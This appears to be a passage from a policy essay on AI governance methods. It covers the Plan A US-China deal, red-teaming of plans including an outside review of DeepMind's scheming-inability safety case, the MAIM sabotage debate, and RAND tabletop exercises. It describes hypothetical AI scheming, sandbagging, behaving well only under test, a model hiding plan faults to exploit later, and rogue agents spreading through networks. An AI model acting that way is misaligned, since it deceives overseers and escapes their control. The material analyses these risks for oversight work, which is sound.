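The team also concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile if its chance of success were below 10%. The reader who quotes this disagrees, because the deal slows America down whether or not the Chinese project succeeds. A government with a 10% chance of success would gain from cheating, on average, if the prize were worth more than nine times what it would lose by failing. A government that expects superintelligence to determine who controls the future might accept those odds, so the deal needs a severe penalty for cheating as well as good inspectors.

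The 48% estimate helps explain why the writers don't want a longer delay. A constant risk of collapse would be about 6% a year, which would give the deal a 27% chance of lasting 20 years and about a 4% chance of lasting 50. The risk might instead fall as countries got used to the deal, or rise as the deal became harder to police. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

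If governments have at most a 15% chance of adopting Plan A, and about a 52% chance of then keeping the deal intact for ten years, the chance of both is no higher than about 8%. But a deal that collapses after six years still gains six years. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the writers, also thinks that partial or badly executed versions would be worth having, because verification and public research provide much of the benefit.

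### Telling hopes from predictions

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve the drafts of Plan A, criticized it in "Selective Optimism". He describes it as an optimistic forecast in which readers can't tell which parts they should aim for and which are there for realism. Many readers reported the same trouble. Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a long review of the responses, adds that any story has to follow one path out of many.

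The supplement helps people who read it, but most people will see only a summary, and it would be better to mark the hopes in the story itself. Ngo also suggested removing the dates, because people would fixate on 2040. But the writers discovered that the verification technology was missing by putting events in order and asking what would exist by the time of each one, so a story without dates would be a weaker test.

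### How the two governments settle disputes

The confusion between hopes and predictions matters most where the governments disagree. In the story's 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American ones want to ban it because safety checks depend on studying a model before its release. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and they threaten and yell at each other. Xi agrees to a ban if America accepts one too.

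The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan contains no procedure for settling such disputes short of destroying data centres. Countries usually sign agreements to escape this kind of bargaining. One of the plan's writers replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, that it would gladly adopt something better, and that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present. That may be true, but here the story goes straight from a dangerous quarrel to a good outcome without explaining why Xi gives way, so by the project's own standard this section needs rewriting.

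### What the plan assumes about politics

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out two unstated political assumptions in it. The first is that by 2028 American leaders will share the AI safety community's view of AI as a race to superintelligence that can't be separated from relations with China. The second is that a government this frightened would leave AI companies in private hands. The reader argues that taking them over would be popular and that American law offers ways to do it, yet none of the five plans includes this.

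Friedman doubts that an alarmed president could do what the story requires. Congress controls spending, courts protect property, states influence energy and construction, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. "An election mandate is not an administrative apparatus," he writes. He would start with crisis hotlines, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse, and treat Plan A as a possible endpoint far in the future.

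Defenders of the plan point to COVID-19, when governments closed businesses and handed out trillions of dollars only weeks after such measures had seemed impossible. The example shows that political limits can shift quickly, but it is a weaker answer to Friedman, because a government newly willing to inspect every data centre would still need to find people able to do the inspections.

### Whether China would agree

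The writers expect China to accept because America has more chips and better models, so an enforced tie would suit China better than losing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether Chinese leaders would agree. It puts America's lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else, so a confident, rising power might not think it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history.

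A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post noticed that the writers distinguish between the interests of the president, Congress and the AI companies, but treat "China" as a single actor. The deal would make ordinary Chinese people much richer while reducing the power of the few leaders who have to sign it. Another commenter replied that those leaders could lose even more, perhaps their lives, if America reached superintelligence first.

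One of the plan's writers accepts that the argument weakens if China catches up, but adds that America would then have more reason to want a deal. But both countries have to want the deal at once, and a bigger American lead makes it more attractive to China and less attractive to America. Friedman similarly argues that the access to research that would attract China is what Washington would be least likely to grant. The deal looks most plausible when neither side is sure of winning, or when both fear the technology more than they fear each other.

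### Leaving research ideas unrestricted

MIRI's draft treaty restricts research into better algorithms, whereas Plan A requires companies to publish theirs. One commenter on the launch post thinks the publication requirement could be fatal, because researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Controls on big data centres would then achieve little. The commenter would allow only vetted researchers to see advanced work, with Chinese officials present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones.

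The AI Futures Project replied that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, though it is open to stricter rules if governments are willing and can limit the harm. Another participant objected to the commenter's alternative because, if only the two governments knew about a very efficient algorithm, each could secretly run it.

The reply to the commenter also stressed that Plan A does try to slow the development of new algorithms. It relies mainly on regulators for this, and Romeo Dean, another of the writers, has conceded that the "load-bearing part" of the slowdown has to come from regulation, not publication alone.

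Another commenter tested this with a rival story. An Indian company publishes a vague paper on a training method that supposedly just makes its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that it also makes the AI smarter and write to the American regulator. The regulator's 200 staff are also dealing with complaints about biased models and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time the regulator has arranged talks with India, companies in Europe and America have probably copied the method. A month later, a safety test gives slightly worse results, and the president has to decide whether to threaten other countries over it.

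The commenter concludes that regulators could not slow algorithmic progress by more than half, and that companies willing to bend the rules would pull ahead. This critique applies scenario scrutiny to its inventors' own work and exposes a weakness. In *AI 2040*, the regulators notice the dangerous discovery at once and have nothing else to deal with.

### The case for an indefinite halt

The same commenter would rather control physical things, through a version of Plan S in which governments destroy many of the world's AI chips, along with the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. If the agreement later collapsed, countries would need perhaps 10 to 20 years to rebuild, which would give them time to negotiate another.

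Plan A leads to the opposite situation. Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, calls its growing stock of chips "dry tinder", because companies could quickly use them to race if the rules broke down. This is a serious objection, since the writers put the chance of a collapse or serious impairment at close to a half. They accept that dismantling the chip industry might be as good as Plan A or better. Their main worry about dismantling it is that a secret project with 100,000 chips, too small to matter much in Plan A, could become powerful if nobody else had many.

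Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written. He expects that people who use AI to help with alignment work will settle on wrong answers and then press on when they should stop. But he still sees some value in trying Plan A, because he thinks the attempt could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

Privacy is another reason to favour a halt. Under Plan A, most advanced AI would run on computers that governments can inspect, at a time when businesses and politicians use AI for almost everything. One of the writers argues that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, but concedes that Plan S, the halt, can seriously claim to be less frightening than Plan A.

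Nobody has yet written out Plan S in as much detail as Plan A, which took its team about a year, so the two are hard to compare. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, calls for competing scenarios because a plan that nobody has worked through is more likely to contain hidden contradictions.

### Scenarios written by a language model

Language models can write policy scenarios much faster than people can. An early example, *Simulating Policy Impacts* (Julia Barnett, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos, 2024), tested the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which require companies to disclose some uses of AI and label some AI-generated content. (Julia Barnett is not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher.) The researchers started with a list of harms that generative AI might cause in the media. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, write pairs of short stories about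 these harms, in which one story takes place without the rules and the other with them.

They then asked 234 people to rate the stories on criteria such as how severe and plausible the harm was. Readers thought the rules would reduce harm to jobs and well-being but do little about security or social cohesion.

With many short stories, planners are less likely to become attached to one future. But the ratings measure only how well a rule seems to work in a story, and almost any rule can look good if the model writes stories in which companies comply. For a stricter test, researchers could tell the model to look for ways each company could get around the rule, then check whether the story still ends well.

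## Red-teaming: having critics attack a written plan

Plan A took about a year to write, and outside readers still found faults in it. In red-teaming, a group called the red team has the job of finding a plan's faults before anyone acts on it. The name comes from Cold War exercises in which the red side played the Soviet Union.

AI companies usually use "red-teaming" to mean trying to make a model misbehave, for example by tricking it into giving instructions for a weapon. Critics of a plan examine an argument instead, and may never use the model. A company needs both, because even if testers fail to make a model misbehave, someone still has to ask whether that result is a good enough reason to release it.

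### How a review works

Defence and intelligence organisations have published procedures for criticising plans. In the British Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Guide* (2013), critics first check a plan's information and reasoning, then look for possibilities the planners ignored, and finally challenge the plan itself. *A Tradecraft Primer*, the American intelligence manual, tells a devil's advocate to pick the assumptions most open to challenge, check the evidence for gaps and deception, and build the best case for a different conclusion.

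The steps below draw on both. Their example is the rule that AI companies must let a public body test their most advanced models before release.

1. Fix the text. The authors freeze one version, number its claims and state which decision it should support. Otherwise they can answer every objection by saying they meant something else.
2. Choose critics who did not write the plan and will not lose money or a promotion by attacking it. Each reads it alone before they meet, so that the first person to speak does not steer the rest.
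3. Attack the evidence. Do such tests find dangerous models? An AI that recognises a test might behave well until it is over.
4. Attack the logic. Even if the tests work, the rule applies only before release, and a company could use a dangerous model internally for months without releasing it.
5. Look for omissions. Perhaps nobody has the power to block a release when a model fails.
6. Rank the faults by how much of the plan they would change. The gap for internal use would force the authors to rewrite the rule, whereas an outdated statistic would not.
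7. Record the replies. For each serious fault, the authors either change the text or explain in writing why they won't.

Without the ranking, authors who receive 80 comments can fix the 70 easiest and report that they dealt with nearly all of them.

### Who should do the criticising

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared three ways for groups of business students to analyse a company's problems. Some groups used devil's advocacy, in which one side attacks the other's proposal. Others used dialectical inquiry, in which one side builds a rival proposal on opposite assumptions and the two sides debate. The rest talked until they agreed. Both kinds of organised conflict led to better recommendations than consensus, and dialectical inquiry was best at identifying good assumptions. But the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to keep working together, which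 matters if the same people have to carry out the plan.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis combined the earlier laboratory experiments. People who received an expert's advice along with a devil's advocate's critique made better decisions than people who received only the advice. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear.

All these experiments used critics who were assigned to disagree. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) compared assigned critics with a person who sincerely held a minority view. They tested three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group did not know, one known to agree with the majority, and one known to hold the dissenting view. Sincere dissent worked better than all three. Adam Grant's *Originals* (2016) puts the difference at 48% more solutions, which also tended to be better.

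The third version is the most surprising, because the advocate believed the argument and still had less effect once the group knew about the role. People seem to discount objections they can attribute to an assigned role. An organisation should therefore look first for someone who already thinks the plan is wrong, and assign a devil's advocate only if it can't find one. These were short exercises, though, and none tracked whether a real plan succeeded.

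### A review of a DeepMind safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outsiders attacked this safety case, each working about one day a week for three months.

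DeepMind argues that a misaligned AI could cause severe harm only if it were as good as the best humans at acting unnoticed and also understood its own situation, such as how people monitor it. According to DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If both claims are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have caused severe harm even if it was misaligned. But if the first claim is wrong, a model could do badly on every test and still be dangerous.

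The reviewers first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts. They then checked its definitions and logic, worked out ways the model might cause harm, and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", arguments that the safety case did not justify using the model. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the developer's temptation to believe it was safe.

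Many of the faults were omissions. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The case covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. It also had no test for when it would expire. This gap is serious because planning and situational awareness make an AI more useful, so DeepMind was presumably working to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe.

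The reviewers' main objection to the logic concerned human oversight. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary supervision stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so an AI under similar supervision would need similar skill to do such harm. Barrett and colleagues offered two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, a bad software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

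Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so that example is weaker than it looks. Neither the Knight Capital nor the CrowdStrike incident involved sabotage. But CrowdStrike still shows that a single change can get past ordinary controls and do severe harm, and a scheming AI might be able to pass off such a change as an honest mistake.

The reviewers thought DeepMind's results were moderate evidence that the model was bad at the tested tasks, but only weak evidence that it would lack the same abilities in real use. The tests also could not rule out *sandbagging*, in which an AI deliberately does worse than it can.

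DeepMind could fairly object to the standard the reviewers applied. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, and judged it as if it were for deployment. They also marked it down for departing from the format of Assurance 2.0, a review method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop. These issues matter less than the missing definitions.

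The review had only one round. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but the review did not include a longer exchange in which DeepMind responded to each fault and revised the text. The exercise therefore shows that outsiders can find serious faults with about four person-months of work, but not that their criticism made anything safer.

The review by Barrett and colleagues also suggests that critics could start with less effort by writing down their doubts after a first reading. Looking back, the team found that many of its later findings were already among the doubts its members had recorded at that stage. Had the team been in closer contact with DeepMind, it could have returned the case then and asked for the missing information. The two members who formally weighed how strongly each result supported each claim found the exercise instructive but the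 output of little direct use.

### The debate over sabotaging rival AI projects

Critics can also attack a strategy meant for countries. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Countries would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seems close to giving its owner sole control of superintelligence. They might begin with covert hacking and escalate as far as physical attacks on data centres. The three argue that governments will make such threats anyway, and that inspections and a clear ladder of escalation would make them less dangerous.

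Researchers at several institutes criticised the proposal in print and its defenders replied, though nobody organised a formal red team. The most useful step was to write the argument as a chain of premises. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* uses three and gives each a probability, conditional on the earlier ones being true. The premises assume, for simplicity, that America is ahead and China does the sabotage.

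| Premise | Probability | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if America alone gets superintelligence | 70% | Even a superintelligence might not be able to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon |
| China therefore sabotages American AI, delaying it by at least six months | 60% | Missile strikes on civilian data centres would break with decades of restraint between nuclear powers |
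| America backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% | China has issued many "final warnings" before, so America may think it is bluffing |

Multiplying the three gives about 25%. The probabilities are one person's judgement, and Delaney had already criticised the proposal with another researcher, Peter Wildeford. But a critic can use the chain to choose which step to attack. The chain also separates a prediction from a recommendation, since someone could think that countries will sabotage each other's AI and still think that nobody should encourage it.

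*Where is the line?* MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. A country must be unable to take the forbidden action without crossing a red line, and its rivals must be able to communicate where that line is and see when someone crosses it. They also need the means and the will to carry out their threat. The threatened cost must outweigh the prize, and the country they are threatening must respond to costs and benefits. (MIRI published the critique in a series whose authors speak only for themselves.)

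Hendrycks had suggested fully automated AI research as a red line. According to the critique, this comes very late, perhaps too late for anyone to respond, and companies approach it gradually, so there may never be an obvious moment to act. METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research supports the second objection, because the speed-up came before anyone had fully automated the work. The reasoning is also circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but without inspections a government may not know when to make the threat.

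Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that a threat can work without a precise line. America has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the grid. This is a good answer to the demand for precision, but a rival may not notice when AI takes over a laboratory's research, as it would notice a power grid failing.

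Researchers at RAND doubted that sabotage could stop an AI project. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates an argument he had made with two RAND colleagues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. MIRI's critique adds that developers could restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

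Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI data centres are huge and hard to put underground, that most laboratories have lax security, and that the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile. They add that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project, since a country that has to protect its data centres will have less to spend on research.

The RAND researchers made a sharper objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country that gives up its AI programme to avoid sabotage loses roughly what it would have lost in an attack, so it may as well continue and hope it isn't attacked. The defenders respond that the threats would at least steer rivals away from the riskiest methods, and that a country that continued anyway would reveal its intentions and justify a stronger response.

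A stronger response would change the kind of deterrence, though, by adding *punishment* (threatening to leave the country worse off even if its project succeeds) to *denial* (threatening to make the project fail). If sabotage only delays AI, a government that expects superintelligence to bring it global dominance probably won't be deterred unless it also fears punishment, such as attacks on things unrelated to AI. MIRI's critique makes this point. The need for punishment seems to be the proposal's biggest weakness, because punishment is more likely than denial to lead to war.

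*Does it make war less likely?* Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other anxiously and might attack over a misreading. Hendrycks and Khoja think this danger comes from the race to superintelligence itself, and that their proposal would reduce it. They are probably right that poor information would make any race dangerous. But a public policy of attacking on suspicion could increase the danger, so critics and defenders need to compare the proposal with specific alternatives.

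Mazarr offers one, in which the two countries would gather better intelligence, keep up with each other's progress, make their societies and data centres harder to damage, and promise not to attack each other's AI. The plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so no government will face a moment when it must strike or lose everything. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making AI infrastructure more resilient.

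These plans conflict with MAIM over what to do next. Under MAIM, data centres should stay exposed. Barnett and Scher point out that laboratories would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. That clashes with Hobbhahn's short-timeline plan, whose minimum goals include preventing model theft. Mazarr's plan would have a government protect and disperse its data centres, which a believer in MAIM might see as preparation for a bid for dominance.

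The exchange led the defenders to state their goal more modestly. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold off destabilising projects for some years until countries can move to something easier to verify. They concede that a red line at automated research may come too late, but they keep the threat of sabotage. For planners who can't settle the dispute, Delaney lists work that would help either way, including research on alignment and on ways to verify an agreement.

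### Britain's National Capabilities Assessment

Governments have begun to red-team their own preparations. Britain's National Capabilities Assessment examines what the state can do in an emergency. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the 2026 assessment covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities and was the first to include red-teaming. The Cabinet Office led it, with support from the Government Office for Science.

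That shows the red-teaming happened, but outsiders can't judge whether it helped without knowing who the critics were, which faults they ranked highest and what officials changed.

According to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan: 2026 Implementation Report*, from the Cabinet Office, a department assesses each risk in the National Security Risk Assessment, and a panel of outside experts with an independent chair already reviews that work. Such panels can correct an estimate for a risk on the list, but a red team should also ask what the list leaves out. This matters for AI because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, Britain's risk register treats AI as a slow-moving problem. They consider the capabilities assessment the only way the British government could currently prepare for a sudden AI crisis. A useful critic would ask whether any of the 23 capabilities in that assessment would let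 officials shut down a model that was copying itself across rented computers.

### Whether AI can be the critic

An AI critic would be quick and cheap, and would have no career to put at risk. But a red team has to judge which faults matter, and there is some evidence that models are weak at this kind of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested models on choosing between the proposals in 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

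Guessing would give 50%, and flipping a coin for each of the 92 pairs would roughly match or beat the best model about 4% of the time, so the model's lead over guessing could be partly luck. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reports a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it, so newer models were not better judges, at least on this test. Even humans are estimated to disagree with the experts' labels nearly a quarter of the time.

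*TASTE* does not test whether models can find faults. A model that can't rank two proposals might still notice that page 4 of a plan contradicts page 30, and a person can check that in a minute. For now, it makes sense to have models produce objections and people decide which ones matter. A better test would be to hide known faults in a plan and count the faults a model finds and the false alarms it raises.

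Two problems would remain even if models became good judges. A model told to object is an assigned devil's advocate, so people may discount its objections. And if the plan is about controlling AI, the model may have an interest in the outcome. A scheming model could deliberately leave out a fault in order to exploit it later.

### Why red teams get ignored or captured

In 2003 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, listed common ways for red teams to fail. Some don't take the job seriously, some are too far from the decision-makers to be heard, and others lose their independence to the organisation they are supposed to criticise. A team that leaks its findings can also lose the decision-makers' trust.

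Leaders most easily ignore criticism that comes after they have spent money and announced the plan. The DeepMind review appeared in April 2026, nearly a year after the safety case and too late to affect the original decision to use the model. AI companies release models quickly, and Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a thorough review could fit their schedules. One option is to review the argument before the test results are in, since missing definitions and bad logic are already visible by then.

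Critics who depend on a company for access or their next contract are usually captured gradually, as they learn which faults it will tolerate hearing about. Critics who keep their distance stay more independent but have less information. The DeepMind reviewers, for example, had to guess what "internal deployment" meant. Barrett and colleagues also acknowledge that developers may respond to public criticism by publishing less.

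Whoever picks the critics can also decide the result. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outsiders known as Team B re-examine its estimates of Soviet military aims. Its members were independent of the CIA's analysts, but many already believed the agency was underestimating the Soviet threat. They concluded that it was, and several of their claims later proved exaggerated. They found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, but suggested that the Soviets might have one. The critics of MAIM had preferences too. MIRI's critique ends by recommending earlier limits on chips and data centres, close to what the institute already wanted.

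Sincere dissenters nearly always have a cause to promote, but Nemeth's results are a reason to use them anyway. The safeguard is to choose critics who disagree with each other as well as with the plan. Whoever will decide on the plan, not its authors, should appoint and pay the critics, and should refuse to approve the plan until its authors have responded in writing to the most serious faults. In an AI company, the same executives may both own the plan and decide on it. If so, only an outside body, such as a regulator, can enforce that rule.

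## Tabletop exercises: having people act out a crisis

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people play decision-makers facing an unfolding crisis. It recreates some of the pressure of a real crisis, when officials may have a few hours rather than the three months that outsiders had to review DeepMind's safety case. Officials in a crisis also can't send a plan back to its authors for the missing parts.

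An exercise could test the rule on testing AI models before release. In the scenario, criminals shut down hospital computers using a model that passed its tests six weeks earlier. The player who runs the testing body wants the model withdrawn and asks which law allows it, but nobody at the table knows. The player who represents the company then points out that other hospitals use the same model to schedule surgery, so withdrawing it would make things worse. A careful reader of the rule could have noticed the missing legal power, but the problem with withdrawal is harder to find on paper because it depends on how someone else responds.

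Acting out a conflict also seems to help people predict how it will end. In 2002, Kesten Green published a test based on six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute. People who only read about a conflict picked the actual outcome 28% of the time, and experts in game theory did so 37% of the time. When people played the opposing sides and negotiated, they reached the actual outcome 64% of the time, though they chose from a short list of outcomes, which people don't have in a real crisis. The large difference probably comes from each side having to react to the other, so an exercise in which nobody plays the opponent may not have the same advantage.

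### How RAND runs its exercises

Infinite Potential, the largest published series of exercises on AI crises, uses a method that RAND calls "The Day After". RAND first used the method to study nuclear proliferation. For RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers took senior security officials and people from the telecommunications industry through an imaginary crisis involving attacks on information systems. In Infinite Potential, 10 to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*).

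1. The players usually become the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. Players represent their department's interests but don't have to imitate whoever really holds the post.
2. An expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. Anything the briefing doesn't mention is as it is today. The players ask questions, discuss options that their imaginary staff have prepared, and recommend what the president should do.
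3. The story moves on and the crisis usually gets worse. After a second briefing and discussion, the players look back at whether their first recommendations were sensible.
4. In some runs, they also work backwards to what the government could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage.
5. A notetaker records the issues the players argued about, the capabilities they wished they had, and the response plans ("playbooks") they wanted somebody to have written. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs.

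In a two-hour exercise with 13 players, each would get about nine minutes to speak, even without briefings. But a short exercise is easier to repeat, and busy people are more likely to come. By October 2025 the team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, according to Girven, one of the RAND researchers behind the series. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts its total in the hundreds.

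RAND uses games mostly because it doubts the US government can deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance. AGI's effects could be huge, but nobody knows what form they will take, so Smith and colleagues expect policy to develop through responses to crises and incidents. Games also suit problems where researchers don't yet know which factors matter or how they are related. And when nobody is an expert on the whole problem, it helps to hear from many kinds of people. Girven says the aim is to be prepared, rather than to predict what will happen.

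### Whom to blame for an attack

Smith and colleagues report on four runs of Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible, and players in every run debated this because the best response to one suspect ruled out the best response to another.

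| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to stop China exploiting it elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| AI agents that nobody controls | Lock down networks worldwide before the agents spread | Necessary partner |

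A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own launched the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories, and they do not communicate. A government that had blamed China in the first week and mobilised near Taiwan would need China's help within days.

The players therefore looked for measures that would be useful whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted the government to develop the ability to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly and, before any crisis, to set up a private channel to China about rogue AI.

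Players made many of their other requests after trying to do something and finding they couldn't. In every run, they wanted to switch off infected machines, but they didn't know which machines were most at risk or whether the government could shut them down at all. Foreign companies may have made many of the robots, so a shutdown might need their cooperation too. Some players proposed physical off-switches, and two groups then worried about security and civil rights. Players also wanted to attack the rogue agents but were unsure how best to do it. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

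Two groups discussed what to ask of the public, but neither could agree. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others thought vigilantes would wreck equipment the response depended on.

One of the most useful observations, which came up in a single run, was that if AI agents had spread through the world's networks, they had probably compromised the phones and email the government needed to organise its response. The premise became less far-fetched in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

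### Depending on a developer's word

In the Two Moonshots scenario, American intelligence reports that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company announces that it has passed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the scenario.

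The players had to judge whether 12 months was realistic for China and whether the American company was right about its own system. They wanted the government to be able to check such things itself. Many were keen to help American companies with investment and looser energy rules, and players also identified private or even classified data the companies could use.

Better information, such as the results of a laboratory inspection, would not have settled every disagreement, because the players seemed to differ over what to fear most. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. A real committee would probably split the same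 way, so it would help to have the argument before a crisis.

European officials faced the same dependence on developers. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe three exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had funded and publicly supported the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. The officials also had no trustworthy way to assess the model except through the company, which had reasons to play down the danger.

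In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safety restrictions and that anyone could download. Any influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer was now useless, much as the pre-release testing rule would be in the British Open Frontier scenario. Officials also lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary operational problem, and wanted thresholds agreed beforehand. They saw public funding and government contracts as ways to get more information from developers.

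The finding that governments lack independent technical expertise is one of the more convincing in the series. It came up in two different scenarios and in four countries, and the players included people who would have to make such decisions in a real crisis. But RAND was involved in designing both exercises, and both scenarios required a government to judge a company's claims. A government could easily test the finding by asking its own technical staff how long they would need to evaluate an unfamiliar model.

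### How much the scenario decides

In the Viral Uplift scenario, a virus that someone made with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs with a total of 119 people. Participants disagreed over whether AI makes biological attacks somewhat easier or changes the threat entirely, and over whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

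Any group that has just spent two hours on a pandemic is likely to want earlier warning of pandemics, so the ranking is weak evidence for funding early warning over, say, control of rogue AI. The case for early warning is still strong because it would also help with a natural outbreak, so even a planner who thinks AI-made viruses are unlikely could support it.

The economic games are harder to interpret. In *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, Shenk, Girven and colleagues (2026) describe 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. The report concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

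All 26 games assumed that AI would cause profound economic disruption, and the players described what would follow. Their agreement is therefore little evidence that the assumption is right, which is a question for labour economists. So far, AI has had little effect on overall employment. The games are better evidence that people who know the existing programmes don't think those programmes would cope if whole occupations disappeared within a year or two.

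RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) also suggests what people outside government could do. Large customers, investors and insurers could require safety measures from AI developers, and unions and employers could plan for workers to change jobs. Small companies that use AI could start by naming an executive responsible for it and listing what they use it for. These ideas are sensible, but they draw on published research and interviews as well as five exercises, so it is hard to tell whether the exercises added anything.

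AI companies are apparently making similar preparations for worst cases, as Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*.

### What a few runs can establish

To recruit players for Robot Insurgency, RAND started with current and former officials whose offices dealt with AI, then added people from agencies that AGI might affect and people whom others recommended. It wanted a mix of technical experts and people who were merely interested. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four groups, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the other 33. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts, so their choices are weak evidence of what a real Principals Committee would do.

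The runs also differed, because the team adjusted the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion. And there were only four runs. If groups like these were evenly split between two policies, all four would still pick the same one by chance one time in eight.

A few runs are more useful for finding problems than for comparing policies, because somebody has to think of a problem only once. Other people can then check it, regardless of who the players were or how RAND chose them. But if one group in four would notice that its phones might be compromised, there is a 32% chance that none of four groups would notice (0.75⁴) and about a 6% chance that none of ten would.

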